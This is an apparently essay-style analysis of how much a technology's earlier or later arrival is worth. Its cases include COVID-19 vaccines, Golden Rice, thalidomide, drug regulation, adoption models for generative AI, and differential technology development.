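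Häggström agrees with most of this, but he raises a puzzle about two of his friends, Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund. On the day they announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, three other mathematicians announced a different proof. Suppose that the groups worked independently, that the second proof adds nothing to the first, and that if neither group had found a proof, the field would have waited another ten years. Then neither group brought the result forward on its own, although together they brought it forward by ten years. Häggström compares this with a hot dog and a bun, which are worth more to him together than apart, but he finds the mathematicians' case stranger because each paper contains everything of value.

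The field gained ten years however the credit is divided, so the puzzle doesn't affect what the earlier date is worth. The councillors who passed the bridge by one vote more than they needed have the same problem of dividing credit. One solution is to give each group five years, the average of what it adds if it comes first (ten years) and if it comes second (none). A group that is still deciding what to work on needs to forecast whether someone else will get there anyway. If Linusson and Wästlund had seen an even chance that someone else would get there on the same day, and otherwise a ten-year wait, they could have expected to contribute five years.

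One of Häggström's readers makes a more troublesome objection, which is that nobody knows when a result will be needed. Google's search engine relied at first on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was by then about a century old. The reader says a fifty-year delay in finding the theorem wouldn't have mattered, but a 200-year delay would have. When the theorem was new, hardly anyone could have worked out how long a delay would matter for web search. Häggström accepts that such judgements are extremely difficult, but replies that researchers have to choose their problems anyway.

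### COVID-19 vaccines

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, shifted the adoption curve almost exactly as in the invented example. The 100 Days Mission is an international plan to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pathogen with pandemic potential. The team fitted a model of the coronavirus's spread to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then moved the start of each country's vaccination campaign 232 days earlier and kept the rollout the same. In the model, this prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 (95 per cent credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million), more than half of them in lower-middle-income countries.

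The simple formula gives a rough check. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* gives the study's higher figure of 19.8 million, based on excess deaths. At the higher rate, 232 days correspond to about 12.6 million deaths prevented, roughly 50% more than in the 2024 model. The formula assumes a steady rate of death, but COVID-19 came in waves. Many countries were also still far from full vaccine use when the count stopped at the end of 2021, so some of the gain would have come later.

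The estimate of 8.33 million deaths prevented also assumes that people would have behaved as they did. Governments with vaccines in the summer of 2020 would probably have reopened schools and shops sooner. When Barnsley and colleagues modelled earlier reopening, the number of deaths prevented fell to 5.76 million, and countries spent a combined 12,600 fewer days under restrictions. In that scenario, part of the benefit of earlier vaccines is a quicker return to ordinary life rather than lower risk.

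The counterfactual date, 20 April 2020, is the weakest part of the estimate if one reads the estimate as a criticism of what happened in 2020. That date is 100 days after the virus's genome was published, and nobody had ever made a vaccine that quickly. The estimate puts a value on moving the date 232 days earlier, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have done so.

The claim that a technology could have arrived a few weeks earlier is easier to defend, because the records show what caused the delay. According to an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022), Pfizer originally planned to consider applying for emergency authorisation after 32 infections among its trial volunteers. It waited for 94 instead, then another eleven days for the safety data that the American regulator wanted and for more evidence that the vaccine worked.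 The economist Garett Jones, quoted in the same article, thought that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. The earlier date is plausible, although the wait did produce better evidence, but the estimate of lives saved is much less certain.

IFP, a science policy think tank, cites a narrower estimate for American nursing homes by Markus Bjoerkheim and Alex Tabarrok. They calculated that starting vaccinations five weeks earlier could have saved about 14,000 lives, and ten weeks earlier about 40,000. Doubling the shift nearly tripled the gain, which can't happen in the simple formula. It can happen when a wave of infection is coming and the extra weeks let more people get vaccinated before it arrives.

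Infection also makes a delay do more harm than an advance does good. In *Evaluating the COVID-19 vaccination program in Japan, 2021*, an earlier schedule reduces infections by 54 per cent, while a later one increases them by 117 per cent. Each person who catches the virus passes it to others, who pass it on again, so each further day of delay can add more cases than the day before.

Protection can wear off, too. *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns* models what would have happened in New South Wales if everyone had been fully vaccinated by the end of July 2021. This would have prevented 930 deaths if immunity never faded, but 440 if it did. The earlier campaign would have made little difference to the later Omicron wave, because actual coverage had almost caught up by November, when more than 92 per cent of people over fifty were fully vaccinated.

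Some estimates vary the speed of adoption, so they don't isolate the value of an earlier date. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* reports that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25 per cent faster could have prevented 15,129 deaths in Rio de Janeiro, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ten days from that of the faster pace. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* finds that vaccinating at half the actual pace, with the same start date, would have led to another 77,283 American deaths by the end of June 2021.

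*Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* predicts deaths among people over sixty in Brazil without a model of the epidemic, using only how many of them had been vaccinated and how badly the epidemic was affecting younger adults. By this method, vaccination saved an estimated 58,000-plus older people in its first seven months, and an earlier start would have saved 47,000 more. These figures leave out anyone the vaccinated people would otherwise have infected.

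### mRNA vaccines

The COVID-19 estimates start from vaccine science as it stood in 2020. IFP asks whether mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, could have been ready years earlier.

Robert Malone, a researcher at the Salk Institute, proposed using mRNA as a drug in 1988. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to alter mRNA so that it could enter a living cell without being rejected. Leading journals had turned the paper down as an incremental improvement, and few people noticed it. Two or three years later Luigi Warren, a researcher at Harvard, was close to giving up on the same problem when someone at a nearby laboratory mentioned their work. Although the discovery was already in print, it hadn't really arrived for him until then.

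IFP blames the delay partly on the failure of related vaccines against HIV, which made funders doubt that mRNA would work. Drug companies also expected little profit from vaccines, and Karikó and Weissman were much better at research than at raising money. IFP thinks the main obstacle was a lack of resources, because companies solved many of the remaining problems within months once governments paid for the work in 2020.

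That inference is weaker than it looks, because after 2013 Moderna greatly improved the fatty coating that carries mRNA into cells, and it could build on this work in 2020. A government that had spent the same money in 2006 would have had to pay for those improvements first, and they might have taken years. IFP also concedes that the sceptics were probably reasonable given what they knew. It doesn't estimate how many years the world lost, so we can't use its account to calculate what an earlier date would have been worth.

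Even if we knew the date, the flow of benefits would be hard to estimate. For COVID-19 alone, a working mRNA platform in 2010 would have been worth little more than one in 2019, since there was no COVID-19 in between. Either would have helped only by making the 2020 vaccines available sooner, perhaps by a few months, because they would still have needed a trial. The rest of the gain depends on what mRNA vaccines would have done against other diseases during the 2010s, which nobody knows.

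The same uncertainty affects how much credit Karikó and Weissman deserve. IFP thinks another team could well have made their discovery, since several were working on similar problems. If so, Karikó and Weissman are responsible for however many years sooner the vaccines arrived because of their work, and for the people who survived the pandemic as a result.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates the harm that a ten-year delay did in India. It measures the harm in disability-adjusted life years, which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they spend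 ill or disabled.

They assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002 and that its use would then have spread along an S-shaped curve, and they compared this with the same curve starting in 2012. Without discounting, the delay loses 2.04 million life years, which is ten years times a benefit of about 204,000 life years a year. Discounted at 3 per cent from 2002, the loss is 1.42 million. As with the invented vaccine, the loss is large without discounting, and discounting makes it smaller.

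These life years are the total loss from a ten-year delay, though Wesseler and Zilberman describe them as lost over the past decade. Farmers would have adopted the rice gradually after 2002, so part of the loss falls after 2012, while the later rollout catches up. The figure also assumes that the rice arrives in 2012, but India still hadn't approved it when the paper was written, so the delay was growing.

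They estimated the annual benefit cautiously. India loses about 2.3 million life years annually to vitamin A deficiency, and in their pessimistic scenario Golden Rice prevents only about 9 per cent of that loss. By contrast, Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity* says that about eight million children died of vitamin A deficiency worldwide during twelve years of delay, and asks whether opponents of genetically modified food are partly responsible. Eight million is the total death toll, and many of those children would have died even if Golden Rice had been on sale. The harm from delay includes only the deaths that the rice would have prevented.

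The date of 2002 is more doubtful. It comes from what experienced breeders and genetic engineers expected around 2000, after researchers had shown that the idea worked. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion piece, goes further and says the rice was technically ready by then apart from regulatory approval. Critics including Glenn Stone and Tom Philpott objected that breeders still had no commercial variety more than a decade later. If the main problem was getting the trait into rice that farmers would want to grow, opponents and regulators caused less of the delay. If breeders would have needed until 2008 anyway, the opposition would have caused four years of delay by 2012 instead of ten, a loss of about 816,000 life years without discounting. If they would have needed until 2012, the opposition would have caused no loss by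 then.

The critics' point also casts doubt on a second calculation. Wesseler and Zilberman inferred from the delay that the Indian government must have feared costs of at least US$199 million a year. This assumes that the government was holding back a finished product. If the rice wasn't ready, it would have been delayed even if the government feared nothing.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation was itself one reason the breeding took so long. Regulators approve one particular insertion of the genes at a time, so breeders had to pick a single modified plant and cross it repeatedly with local varieties. Without that rule, they could have put the genes into many varieties at once, improving their chance of success and saving time. If this is right, regulation caused some of the years of delay that the critics blame on agronomy. To work out how many, someone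 would have to estimate how quickly breeders would have succeeded by modifying many varieties at once.

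## What a later date can buy

India lost life years while it waited for Golden Rice, but a delay can also have benefits. A regulator who asks for another year of tests usually hopes to improve the chance that the technology works and does no harm. Whether the year is worth it depends on how much that chance improves and how much good would be lost if the technology failed.

### The waiting condition

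Suppose the design of the town's bridge might be unsound, with a chance *p* that the bridge collapses soon after it opens. The town would never build another, so it would lose the whole benefit. The engineers offer to spend one more year on the foundations. Let *N* be the number of years of benefit remaining after that extra year.

If the town opens the bridge now, it can expect (1 − *p*) × (*N* + 1) years of benefit. If it waits, and the engineers lower the chance of collapse by Δ, it can expect (1 − *p* + Δ) × *N*. Waiting is better when

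Δ > (1 − *p*) / *N*.

This is the *waiting condition*. If the town waits, it has a slightly better chance of getting all *N* years of service, but it gives up one year, which it would have had only if the bridge stood.

With *p* at 20 per cent, the extra year has to lower the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points if *N* is 100, and by more than 2 points if *N* is 40. Pure time preference works like a short horizon. At 3 per cent a year, an endless stream of benefits counts for about 33 years' worth, so the threshold is 2.4 points. The threshold also depends on whose years *N* includes. In his paper on superintelligence, Bostrom makes a similar comparison for people now alive, who have only decades left.

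The council can ask the same question again each year. Suppose each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so that the first year reduces it from 20 per cent to 18. If *N* is 100, the council should wait seven years. It should then open the bridge, even though the risk of collapse is still about 9.6 per cent, because an eighth year would remove slightly less risk than the threshold. If *N* is 40, waiting the first year only breaks even.

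Looking one year ahead can mislead when the results come all at once. A three-year test that reveals nothing until it ends fails the condition in its first year, but is still worth running if it lowers the risk by more than about three times the one-year threshold.

More waiting is justified when a failure would also destroy things that people already have. If the collapse would wreck the harbour, a loss equal to *L* years of the bridge's benefit, the threshold falls to (1 − *p*) / (*N* + *L*). With *p* at 20 per cent and both *N* and *L* at 100, the threshold is 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.8.

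If the engineers learn nothing and fix nothing, Δ is zero, and the town loses a year and then takes the same risk next spring. So anyone who proposes a delay needs to explain what will be different at the end of it. Waiting can still help without any such change if the harbour would have gone on earning money, because a later collapse destroys fewer years of its earnings. But at a 20 per cent risk, this justifies waiting only if the harbour is worth more than four times as much per year as the bridge, and in that case the town would be better off with no bridge.

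All this assumes that each year of delay reduces the total benefit by a year. But the sixty-year bridge with no successor provides sixty years of use whenever it opens, so someone who doesn't mind who gets the benefit should accept a delay for any improvement in safety, however small.

### Defences and institutions

A delay gives people time to find out what the harms are and to prepare for those they already suspect. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers the worry that someone will use AI to forge the historical record. Libraries could put genuine documents on a ledger now, with time stamps that nobody can alter. A forger who later produced a document supposedly from before 2024 would have no such stamp for it. The defence works only if the libraries act before convincing forgeries are common.

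Institutions also take time to build. Gans describes a proposal by Hadfield and Clark in which governments would license private regulators and set them targets, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions. Banks and social media companies would be required to hire one of these regulators. A government could start on this before it knew which harms would appear.

A delay may also keep alternative designs available. Gans points to nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors, and later builders found it hard to switch to designs that might have been safer or more efficient. If a harm appears once one design is far ahead, a regulator may have no workable alternative.

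None of this happens just because time passes. Somebody has to fund the libraries and the rival designs, and a government that postpones a technology without funding them may gain very little. People can also change the order in which the technology and the defences arrive by speeding up the defences and leaving the technology alone.

### Why a race can start too early

Even a technology with no risks can arrive too soon, because developing it takes money and people away from other uses. Suppose a project costs 2,000 and money earns 10 per cent a year elsewhere. Waiting a year saves 200, so the project should start only when its benefits reach 200 a year. If better tools will also cut the cost by 50 over the next year, waiting saves 250.

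Barzel argued in *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968) that competition can make an invention arrive before its best date. Haddock illustrates the argument with farmland in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*. A farmer's labour and equipment produce 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, their annual output would rise by 10 each year as the western population grows, reaching 200 in some future year *t*. The best time to move is year *t*, because before then the farmer produces more in the East.

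But if the land belongs to whoever settles it first, nobody will wait that long. One farmer will move in the year before *t*, accepting 190 instead of 200 to own the plot for good. Knowing this, another will move in the year before that. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, somebody settles the plot ten years early, when it produces only 100 a year. The West still gets its farm, but the losses before *t* exactly cancel the gains after it, so the race has used up the farm's whole value.

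Firms racing for a patent may each truthfully say that if they wait, a rival will get there first, and the technology arrives sooner because they act on this belief. So a firm's willingness to pay for an early arrival isn't evidence that it is worth the money to anyone else.

In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, Kitch says that Barzel compared technological information to a fishery that everyone is free to exhaust, and suggested auctioning the exclusive right to develop a technology. The winner, having no rivals, could wait for the best date. Haddock likes auctions for land and seabeds, but points out that nobody can auction an invention no one has imagined yet. His compromise is patents that expire. The smaller prize makes the race to invent start later, but with no prize at all, few people would do the research.

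The farm example assumes that the winner collects the whole surplus, but inventors often don't. As Gans notes, economists have usually worried that innovation comes too slowly. Hopenhayn and Squintani find forces that lead firms to patent too early and others that lead them to patent too late. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, adds that a patent obtained earlier also expires earlier, so consumers get some of the value that Barzel's racers seem to waste. This doesn't justify a race that starts ten years too soon, but it makes a short one look less wasteful.

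### Arriving in steps

A technology can arrive gradually without arriving late. Suppose doctors plan to give a new medicine to a million people. Unknown to them, it harms one patient in a hundred, and the harm takes a year to show. If all million start at once, the medicine harms 10,000 people before anyone knows. If 10,000 people start first, it harms 100, and the other 990,000 never take it. If this smaller group starts a year before the planned date, a medicine that proves safe can still reach everyone else on time.

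The benefit here comes from having time to correct a mistake between steps. Postponing a launch to everybody at once would help only if the extra tests happened to find the problem. If the small group doesn't start early, though, the steps make people wait longer for the technology, as any slow rollout does.

Introducing a technology in steps helps only when the harm shows up on a small scale and somebody is looking for it. A town that first opens its bridge only to pedestrians won't learn how lorries will affect the high street. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but has broader effects on people's behaviour once a company deploys it.

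### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug was introduced with little caution. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, advertisements called it completely safe and doctors handed out free sample packets.

According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the American company Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. Kelsey, a pharmacologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without further studies. The FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that the company's evidence "looked more like testimonials". In November 1961 the drug came off the German market because it was causing severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application four months later.

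Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. WETA puts the number in Germany alone at more than 2,500. In the United States, the drug harmed about 17 children. Their mothers had taken samples from doctors who were supposedly testing it, or had got it abroad.

The number of American children the delay spared is hard to estimate, because the drug would have been on sale for at most fourteen months before the German withdrawal. The United States had about three times as many people as West Germany. Scaling the German figure to that population, and to fourteen months out of roughly four years, gives a little over 2,000 children. This estimate is crude, since sales varied over the four years, but the true number is unlikely to be small. The drawback of the delay was that Americans had one fewer sedative available.

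Kelsey first held thalidomide back before she knew about the birth defects. *Thalidomide-Revisited* attributes the FDA's refusal to reports of nerve damage in adults. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, a doctor named Leslie Florence had described patients with tingling feet and hands after eight months to two years on the drug. Routine tests on rodents had found it non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*. So the American delay worked largely because other countries were using the drug and finding out what it did. If every country had waited fourteen months and run only the usual tests, they might all then have approved it.

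### Drugs that came late

In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective. The law already required proof of safety, and that requirement had kept thalidomide off the American market, so the thalidomide case doesn't show that the new requirement was needed.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, concluded that the amendments greatly reduced drug innovation. He compared what patients saved by not buying useless drugs with what they lost by not having good ones, and found that the net loss was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports his estimate that the law cost $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. According to a later Cato Institute article, approvals of innovative new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s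 to 17 a year after 1965, while development times rose from a couple of years to most of a decade.

A fall in new drugs after 1962 may not be entirely due to the law, because companies might also have been running out of easy discoveries. The Becker Friedman Institute notes that Peltzman faced the challenge of showing how many of the missing drugs would have been ineffective. His method also relies partly on what consumers were willing to pay, which is a poor guide to hidden harm. Thalidomide, for example, was one of the world's best-selling drugs. But patients who can't get a new drug may turn to something untested and unregulated, which a count of missing drugs leaves out.

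The waiting condition explains how both Kelsey and Peltzman could be right. A hypothetical drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5 per cent chance of an undetected danger that would kill 10,000 people before anyone withdrew it. Another year of testing would have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the danger if it exists. On average, that year would save 250 lives (half of 5 per cent of 10,000) but lose 950 (95 per cent of 1,000), so the regulator should approve the drug now. If the drug were a sedative that saved nobody, the same test would be well worth a year's delay.

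Regulators may still take too long to approve a life-saving drug. Parents can point to a child whom a bad drug harmed, but hardly anyone can identify a patient who would have lived if a good drug had come a year sooner. President Kennedy honoured Kelsey for refusing to approve thalidomide, but no regulator gets that kind of recognition for approving a good drug promptly.

### A model of slow adoption

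In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that could spread to every sector and might prove very harmful. Their main example is generative AI. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable by then.

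A sector should switch when

this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss from being stuck).

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that a sector using the technology can't go back. The loss covers all the later years in which the sector suffers the damage and loses what the old technology would have produced.

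In their worked example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent a year and *η* is a half. A disaster does damage worth between one and five times a sector's output with the new technology. Under their rule for updating beliefs, *μ*, the chance that a disaster will ever come, falls to about 8 per cent after twenty years without one and about 3 per cent after forty. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first, and the most dangerous ones last. If the new technology improves at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, full adoption should take about forty years.

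If the new technology improves at 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost sixty years. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt later in this model because a better technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because losing a few years at the start matters little if most of the technology's value lies in a distant and very rich future. This result depends on the potential damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the new technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

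Irreversibility matters even more. If *η* were zero, the right-hand side of the condition would also be zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better than the old. If a disaster came, everyone would drop the technology at once. When *η* is a half, a sector that switches gives up the chance to decide later with more information.

The model also reduces the downside of delay by assuming that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. Real companies often pay for improvements out of sales and learn from customers, so slow adoption could hold the technology back. The model also leaves out safeguards, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption might be best if regulation or something else could prevent misuse. They warn that the right values for most of their numbers are very uncertain, so the forty years is better read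 as an illustration than as a forecast.

They don't expect firms to wait that long unless someone makes them. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the sectors where it could do the most harm may adopt it first. Social media companies, for example, might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. One remedy in the model is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

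### Harms that only use reveals

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate even if nobody has adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and objects that some harms come to light only when people use the technology. He instead assumes that more use makes discovering the harm more likely.

His model has two periods. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, the technology is worth using only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25 per cent. Now suppose full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can then stop. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the first period loses 0.2 on average, but the chance to continue if the technology proves safe is worth 0.63,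 so trying it is better than leaving it alone.

If people can't stop, the answer is more moderate. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, they would adopt fully if they had no hope of learning more, but with learning they should adopt only about two thirds of the way at first. At 26 per cent, they would otherwise not adopt at all, and now they should go nearly half way. (Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft don't follow from the payoffs he states; these figures come from the payoffs.)

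The objection seriously weakens the case for staying away from a technology altogether. If the sectors in Acemoglu and Lensman's economy learned only from use, *μ* would stay at 20 per cent for as long as they all abstained, and waiting would achieve nothing. But half of the sectors that adopted the technology would still be stuck with the damage if things went wrong, so the sensible plan would be to start small, in sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Their model already recommends adopting in that order, but starting later. They acknowledge that people might learn something from early use, and suggest that later work could study experiments in a few sectors.

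How large the trial needs to be depends on the harm. Gans assumes that using a technology at half its full scale gives only half the chance of discovering the harm. For a drug, closely observing a few thousand patients may reveal most of what millions would, so the trial can stay small. He agrees that testing before release suits drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a laboratory as outside it. It works less well when the result depends on how people respond. With AI in schools, for example, pupils may lose motivation at first but gain new ways of learning later.

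People also learn little from using a technology if nobody keeps proper records. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* recounts that more than 15,000 Americans received thalidomide in what the company called clinical trials, about a fifth of them women of childbearing age. In August 1962 the government announced that doctors had observed no abnormalities in these patients' children, but some appeared in later counts.

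De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, traces a further difficulty to a 1980 book by David Collingridge. People can still change a technology early on, before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, it is so entrenched that they can hardly change it. One common answer is to design technologies that are easy to alter or abandon. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms this lowers *η*, so it is an alternative to waiting. But as de Jong points out, designers need some idea of the harms in advance to know what to keep flexible, and some harms don't depend on the design. A large quantum computer, for example, could break the codes that now protect private data, and that ability is inherent in the machine. Extra years before it arrives would be useful mainly if people spent them replacing the codes.

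## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

If banks and governments replace their encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, the machine will do little harm to privacy. If they finish six years afterwards, whoever owns one can read other people's secrets for those six years. Even if the computer and the new encryption are both inevitable, the amount of harm depends on which comes first and by how much.

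### The exposed interval

Suppose researchers will create a hazardous technology in year 10 and a remedy for it in year 16. The six years in between are the *exposed interval*. If a funder brings the remedy forward by four years, to year 12, the interval shrinks to two years. Delaying the hazard by four years has the same effect if the remedy stays on schedule. But delaying both by four years leaves an interval of six years, from year 14 to year 20.

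If a hazard carries a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year before its remedy arrives, the total risk is about 17 per cent when the remedy comes six years after the hazard and about 6 per cent when it comes two years after. Once the remedy is due before the hazard, bringing it forward more does not reduce this risk any further.

Whether delaying a hazard shortens the period of danger depends largely on when people start work on the remedy. If they ignore the hazard until it arrives and then need six years to find a remedy, the danger lasts six years no matter when the hazard arrives. Delaying the hazard by a century would postpone those six years but not shorten them. People would have to start earlier or work faster to shorten the danger.

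Uncertainty about the dates tends to lengthen the expected interval. Suppose the remedy is equally likely to arrive in year 8 or year 24. Its average date is still year 16, but the expected exposure is seven years instead of six, because the remedy arrives either two years early, with no exposure, or fourteen years late. Bringing it forward by four years would then save only two years of exposure on average, since half the time it would have come soon enough already.

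A remedy also has to be in use to be effective. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, that proper use lagged for many years, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. With encryption, the remedy has to be in use well before the hazard arrives, because a spy can copy an encrypted message today and keep it until a quantum computer can read it. If a message must stay secret for ten years, the new codes have to be in use at least ten years before such a computer exists.

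### Differential technology development

Sandberg traces the idea of speeding up defences to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The modern version of this idea comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a technology that is profitable and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. He thought people have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, his term for slowing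 dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence. He said that people would face its dangers eventually, whatever they did. If it came early, it could help them defend against self-copying machines, whereas having the machines first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose each technology carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe when people face it unaided, and superintelligence would halve the risk from the machines. The chance of surviving both is 85.5 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 81 per cent if the machines do. But if people used the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 4 per cent, the chance of surviving both with the machines first would be 86.4 per cent. So Bostrom's ordering is right only if waiting wouldn't make superintelligence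 much safer.

Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recast the idea as a way of using the interactions between technologies. A funder looks for one technology that reduces the risk from another and tries to change their relative timing. Sandberg, a co-author, defines three kinds of technology worth speeding up.

A *safety technology* modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does when it cuts the emissions of a coal power station. A *defensive technology* reduces the danger without modifying its source, as a vaccine would if somebody released an engineered virus. Sandberg's example of a defensive technology is seat belts and airbags, but manufacturers build these into the car, so the distinction between safety and defensive technologies is not sharp. A *substitute technology* provides the same benefit with less risk,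 as solar panels do when they replace coal.

These technologies depend on different people. Carbon capture works only if the owners of power stations install it, and they may gain nothing from doing so. People who fear a virus can get vaccinated whatever the virus's makers do, and people who want cheap electricity will switch to solar panels once the panels are cheap enough, whether or not they care about the climate.

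Sandbrink and colleagues later claimed less for the idea. In the 2022 version of their paper, they called it a principle of responsible innovation, but they retitled the paper in a 2023 revision and now describe the idea as one way to generate policies, which governments should then judge on wider grounds. It works only if people can foresee what the technologies will do and influence when they arrive. The group finds that both are sometimes possible.

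### Vaccines before voyages

Sandberg imagines histories in which familiar technologies arrived in a different order. He sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks having them first would have prevented the massive epidemics that European ships brought to the New World. Chinese writers documented inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older.

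A different order might not have been enough. Somebody would have had to carry the vaccine across the Atlantic and give it to people the invaders had come to conquer. Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that one side can use a vaccine as a weapon by withholding it. He adds that invaders reportedly infected native populations with smallpox on purpose, relying on their own immunity. Vaccinated conquerors could have done this with even less risk to themselves.

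In Sandberg's other case, spaceflight comes before nuclear weapons. He claims only that people might then have settled other planets before anyone could fight a nuclear war, making a war on Earth less likely to kill everyone. Spaceflight would have had to come long before the bomb, since nobody has settled even the Moon since astronauts first walked on it in 1969. The rivalry that led to the Moon landing was also a nuclear rivalry, so without the bomb governments might have spent much less on rockets. If they had built the rockets anyway, the first country to make a bomb would have had a fast way to deliver it.

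Such cases are good evidence that the laws of nature allow more than one order, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have chosen a different one. A ruler in 1400 could not have done so, because he did not know that ships would carry diseases to America and had no way to get a vaccine developed.

### Solar panels

Solar power is a better test, because governments and engineers set out to speed up its development as a substitute for fossil fuels. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it to about a ninth. A government that buys panels while they are expensive therefore makes them cheap sooner. Drago also credits subsidies with sustaining renewable energy until it could compete.

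Sandberg doesn't estimate how many years this gained. The substitute came very late, after people had been burning coal on a huge scale for more than a century. But Sandbrink and colleagues think the approach can still be useful when a harmful technology is already widespread. Solar power supports their view, because each year of cheap panels can prevent some emissions.

Governments and companies are trying to prepare defences before other hazards arrive. Google and the American spy agency NSA are among those hurrying to deploy codes that a quantum computer can't break. Sandberg also wants better screening at the companies that make DNA to order. These companies can compare orders with a list of known pathogens, but he thinks future screening will have to do more.

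### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has done more than any other writer to turn the idea into a movement. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade's delay is extremely harmful. But he thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit won't automatically find the right direction. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments acted through the Montreal Protocol. He named his approach *d/acc*, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

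Buterin differs from Bostrom over who should hold the protective technologies. Bostrom's 2002 list of them included surveillance, and he favoured even advances that help attack and defence equally, if responsible countries make them. Buterin wants defences that work even if the wrong people are in charge, because the authorities may be the source of the danger.

*d/acc* (2025) describes an imagined pandemic in 2042. Many buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it. About 60 per cent of people follow advice to wear a mask or stay at home when a test is positive. That is enough to stop the virus spreading, and it is gone within two months. People are exposed for only a short time because most of the defences were in place before the virus existed.

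Buterin also lists progress since his first essay, including work on open-source vaccines and growing interest in clean indoor air. The list is his own, and he doesn't say how much sooner any of it happened because of defensive acceleration. It is evidence that people are doing the work, but we can't use it to estimate how many exposed years they have saved.

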